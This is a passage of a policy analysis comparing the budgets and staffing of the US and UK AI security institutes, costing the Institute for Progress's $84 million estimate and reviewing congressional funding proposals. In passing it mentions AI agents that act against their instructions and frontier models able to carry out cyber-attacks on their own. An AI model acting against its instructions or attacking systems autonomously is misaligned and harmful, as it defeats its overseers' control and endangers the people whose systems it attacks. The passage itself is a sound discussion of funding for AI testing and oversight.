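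Britain also spreads the work across several bodies. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a breakdown of the October 2026 Budget by the trade association techUK, puts the institute's £120 million at less than 30% of the more than £415 million for AI security. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate AI agents that act against their instructions. The UK institute can also use public supercomputers without paying for them out of its £66 million. Counting other agencies only on the American side would therefore be as misleading as leaving them out.

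The fairest ratio of UK to US spending on the institutes themselves in 2025/26 is six to one, or about five to one without the grants. Both ratios are based on planned or permitted spending. NIST may have committed only about $6 million to its institute in fiscal 2024, and if it spent as cautiously in later years, the real gap was wider.

### Spending per employee

The UK institute says it has "over 100" technical staff, so its £66 million comes to at most £660,000 (about $884,000) for each of them. With 150 technical staff, it would be £440,000 (about $590,000). Most of it does not go on technical salaries, since the highest salary the institute normally advertises is £145,000. The money also covers pensions, support staff, grants, computing and payments to participants in experiments.

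The equivalent cost per person for the US institute is less reliable. It can't be calculated from the estimate of 33 staff in 2026, because that estimate already assumes a cost per person. For October 2024, the outside estimate of a dozen staff gives $833,000 each if NIST used the whole $10 million and $500,000 if it used $6 million. Both figures cover all staff, and the institute was still hiring at the time.

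If Transformer is right that the UK institute had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff of the US institute, it spent at most about twice as much per person. If it had four times the staff, it spent about one and a half times as much per person. Higher UK spending per person is plausible because the UK institute did more work that had costs beyond salaries.

Exchange rates don't distort this comparison much for senior staff. At $1.34 to the pound, the top British salary is $194,300, just under the federal ceiling of $195,200. Junior staff cost less in Britain, where technical salaries start at £65,000, or about $87,000. Lower junior pay therefore explains part of Britain's lead in staff numbers.

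### What would the assigned tasks cost?

IFP took the institute's tasks from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement of the institute's new name, and sorted them into four areas of work. It estimated the staff each area would need after speaking to members of AI testing organisations and comparing its numbers with the UK institute's. It then estimated the cost of two versions of the institute.

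| Area of work | Cost in the full version | What the limited version would do |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5m | Hire some experts, without hackathons or joint work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6m | Basic tests and baseline standards |
| Monitoring AI and running tests | $13.7m | Core tests for weapons, hacking, hidden flaws and Chinese propaganda, with little input to the intelligence agencies |
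| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2m | Two meetings a year and a small team for international standards |

The four areas add up to $52.0 million. If it all went on technical staff, at IFP's $350,000 per employee, this would pay for about 149 people. Adding one support post for every six of them would raise the cost to $60.7 million. IFP's additions of 10% for other overheads and then 18% for contracts, grants and computing bring it to $78.7 million, about $5 million short of IFP's published total of "up to" $84 million. The difference may be extra posts for leaders and for staff who brief officials.

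Under the limited version, at $26 million, the institute could still test new American and foreign models for the most serious dangers. But it could not help companies plan for incidents involving AI, and it would have little time for the planned centre through which banks and utilities would warn each other of AI-enabled attacks.

### How reliable is the $84 million?

IFP applies the same $195,200 salary to everyone. It admits that this is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers, some of whom it wants NIST to hire under special rules that allow higher pay. These errors partly cancel out, but the total is sensitive to pay because almost everything else in the estimate is a percentage of staff costs. If the average salary were $250,000 and other costs per person stayed the same, the full version would cost about $97 million.

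The total may also count some of NIST's internal costs twice, because IFP's $350,000 per person already includes a share of them before the extra 10% is added. Without the 10%, the total would be about $76 million. The share included in the $350,000 is an average for laboratories full of scientific instruments, which an institute that mostly tests software does not need.

The computing allowance is only 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or $5.7 million a year in the full version. At the illustrative full prices used earlier, that would buy about 27 test campaigns with 100 steps per run, but only seven with 200 steps. This is small for an institute that is supposed to test every important model as AI agents take on longer tasks. Raising the allowance to 40% would bring the cost of the full version to about $107 million, and staff would still be the main expense.

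IFP also expects that finished tests "can run for many years" before they need major changes, so the engineers who built them can move on to other work. This is doubtful because models have improved rapidly on the UK institute's hacking tasks, and a test that models nearly always pass no longer shows much. If the engineers had to keep replacing tests, they could not move on as IFP plans.

IFP's $84 million estimate is close to the UK institute's $88.4 million, but the match is weak support for the estimate because IFP used the UK institute as a guide to staffing. The task list is also debatable, because the Action Plan recommends work to agencies without legally requiring it and includes things like hackathons that matter less than testing. The plan also dates from 2025, so IFP's costing cannot show that $10 million was too little for the US institute's narrower job in 2024. The institute's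 main obligation that year was to help produce guidance under President Biden's executive order, and NIST did that with $10 million or less and some borrowed staff.

Even after these corrections, the lowest estimate of the full list's cost is $76 million. That is far more than $10 million or $15 million, and five times what the institute had.

### What did officials and lawmakers think it needed?

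The table compares the main proposals. The third column shows each sum divided by $454,000, the cost per employee in IFP's model, including computing and contracts. The last column compares each sum with the UK institute's planned budget for 2025/26.

| Proposal for the US institute | Sum per year | Staff it would support | Share of the UK's £66m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 limit plus TMF share | $15m | 33 | 17% |
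| House bill, as the committee approved it in 2026 | $20m | 44 | 23% |
| IFP, limited version | $26m | 57 | 29% |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27m | 59 | 31% |
| President's request for fiscal 2025 | $50m | 110 | 57% |
| IFP, full version | $84m | 185 | 95% |
| Obernolte's amendment, 2026 | $100m | 220 | 113% |

The fiscal 2025 request, which also covered NIST's other duties under the executive order, was for a very different plan from IFP's $84 million proposal. NIST planned to spend most of the increase outside the agency and to have only 72 AI posts. IFP would spend less than 10% of its total outside and hire more than twice as many people. NIST's approach is faster if the experts are unwilling to join the government, but it leaves the government with fewer people who can judge the results.

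The Trump administration asked for less in its fiscal 2027 request. According to IFP, the request was for a base of $11 million plus $16 million for the institute's new testing and analysis. The administration wrote it before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyber-attacks on their own. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the Senate's spending bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole but no sum for the institute.

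Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the largest sum. His bill to establish the institute in law, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorise, but not appropriate, $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. In June 2026 he offered a one-line amendment raising the figure to $100 million (House Science Committee, *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, 2026), then withdrew it. Roll Call reports that he called the lower figure "insufficient" but accepted that nobody could yet know exactly how much the institute needed.

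The House Science Committee's official record lists the amendment as offered and withdrawn. Transformer's sources instead said that a procedural rule had stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them, because the bill could not exceed a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The official record is better evidence on this point, but the ceiling may still explain why Obernolte withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew a proposal to let the institute hire as many technical experts as its work required. The committee then approved the bill by 29 votes to none.

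Members of both parties were willing to support a larger sum. The Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that he fully supported amendments to raise it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, later said she would have voted for the $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

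Obernolte has not published a calculation behind the $100 million. The figure first appeared in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a draft he wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan that would authorise $100 million a year for three years. That draft gave the institute major new duties, such as licensing private auditors and receiving reports of serious incidents. Obernolte proposed the same amount for the committee's bill, which mostly put the institute's existing work into law, and this suggests that he picked a round number. At a hearing in July 2026, he still thought the right figure would be "closer to $100 million a year".

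At the same hearing, he asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, whether the institute had enough. Kratsios replied that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. Kratsios wanted it to recruit experts for "tours of duty", which he said required money. He gave no sum, and the administration had requested $27 million, so he was not endorsing $100 million. But by 2026 the White House, the committee's chairman and its senior Democrat all thought $10 million was too little.

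NIST could find the money in its own budget, but not easily. IFP suggests taking it from the laboratories' budget, which it considers about 70% flexible. Raising the institute from $15 million to $26 million would take about 1.3% of the laboratories' $843.9 million budget for fiscal 2026, and raising it to $84 million would take 8.2%. NIST would probably need the consent of the appropriations committees, because that year's agreement contains the words "up to $10,000,000", which IFP doesn't address. IFP's other suggestion, a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses, could help with equipment but not with permanent salaries.

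### Could others do the work?

A smaller budget would be enough if other organisations did part of the testing. IFP's $84 million estimate already assumes some of this. It expects the institute to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers together with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. It assigns few people to testing models' general abilities because companies already do that well, and it leaves much of the research on hidden flaws to people outside government. A much lower figure would therefore require other organisations to take on more of the institute's central work.

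The Department of Energy is the most obvious alternative home for the institute, because it has supercomputers, nuclear expertise and experience handling secret information. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have considered moving the institute there, or to the defence or state departments, partly because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth can conflict with safety. A richer department could share more equipment and staff. But the tests would need the same number of skilled people in any department, and a move would disrupt a small team. Borrowing staff or selling tests to other agencies is simpler, although IFP thinks that even together these measures could not pay for its limited version.

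Private evaluators are another option. Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, licensed "independent verification organizations" would audit the developers of frontier models. The institute would set the auditors' qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, read their reports, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. It could also charge fees to the auditors and to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, up to the cost of this work, so companies could pay for much of the system instead of taxpayers. Obernolte and Trahan's draft still authorises $100 million for the institute, presumably because the government needs its own experts to judge the quality of the audits.

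Without such a law, companies choose their evaluators. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit these firms' access and stop using them. In the same article, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights non-profit, asked what role government testing has if companies set up their own evaluations or hire outsiders. One answer is that the companies do not pay the government's testers and so cannot end their contracts. This advantage is limited, because government testers also need the companies' agreement to see unreleased models.

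Another objection is that the US institute lacked influence more than money. IFP cites the government's confused response to Mythos as evidence that the government was unprepared. The White House had to improvise a task force, and the country's cybersecurity agency still had no access to the model weeks after its release. A better-funded institute might have given an earlier warning, but it could not have given another agency access to the model. Transformer reports that the institute seems to have tested Mythos days before the government took the model offline, with little effect on that decision. In June 2026 the administration also stopped the institute from publishing its assessments.

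Transformer contrasts this with the UK institute, which also has no regulatory powers but works closely with other agencies and whose chief technology officer advises the prime minister. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic's reports on recent models list several weaknesses that the UK institute found and none that the US institute found. The US institute may have reported weaknesses privately, so this is limited evidence about its work. Obernolte and Trahan tried to address the lack of influence with a draft that would, at almost no cost, guarantee the institute's director a place in White House discussions of AI policy and let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council.
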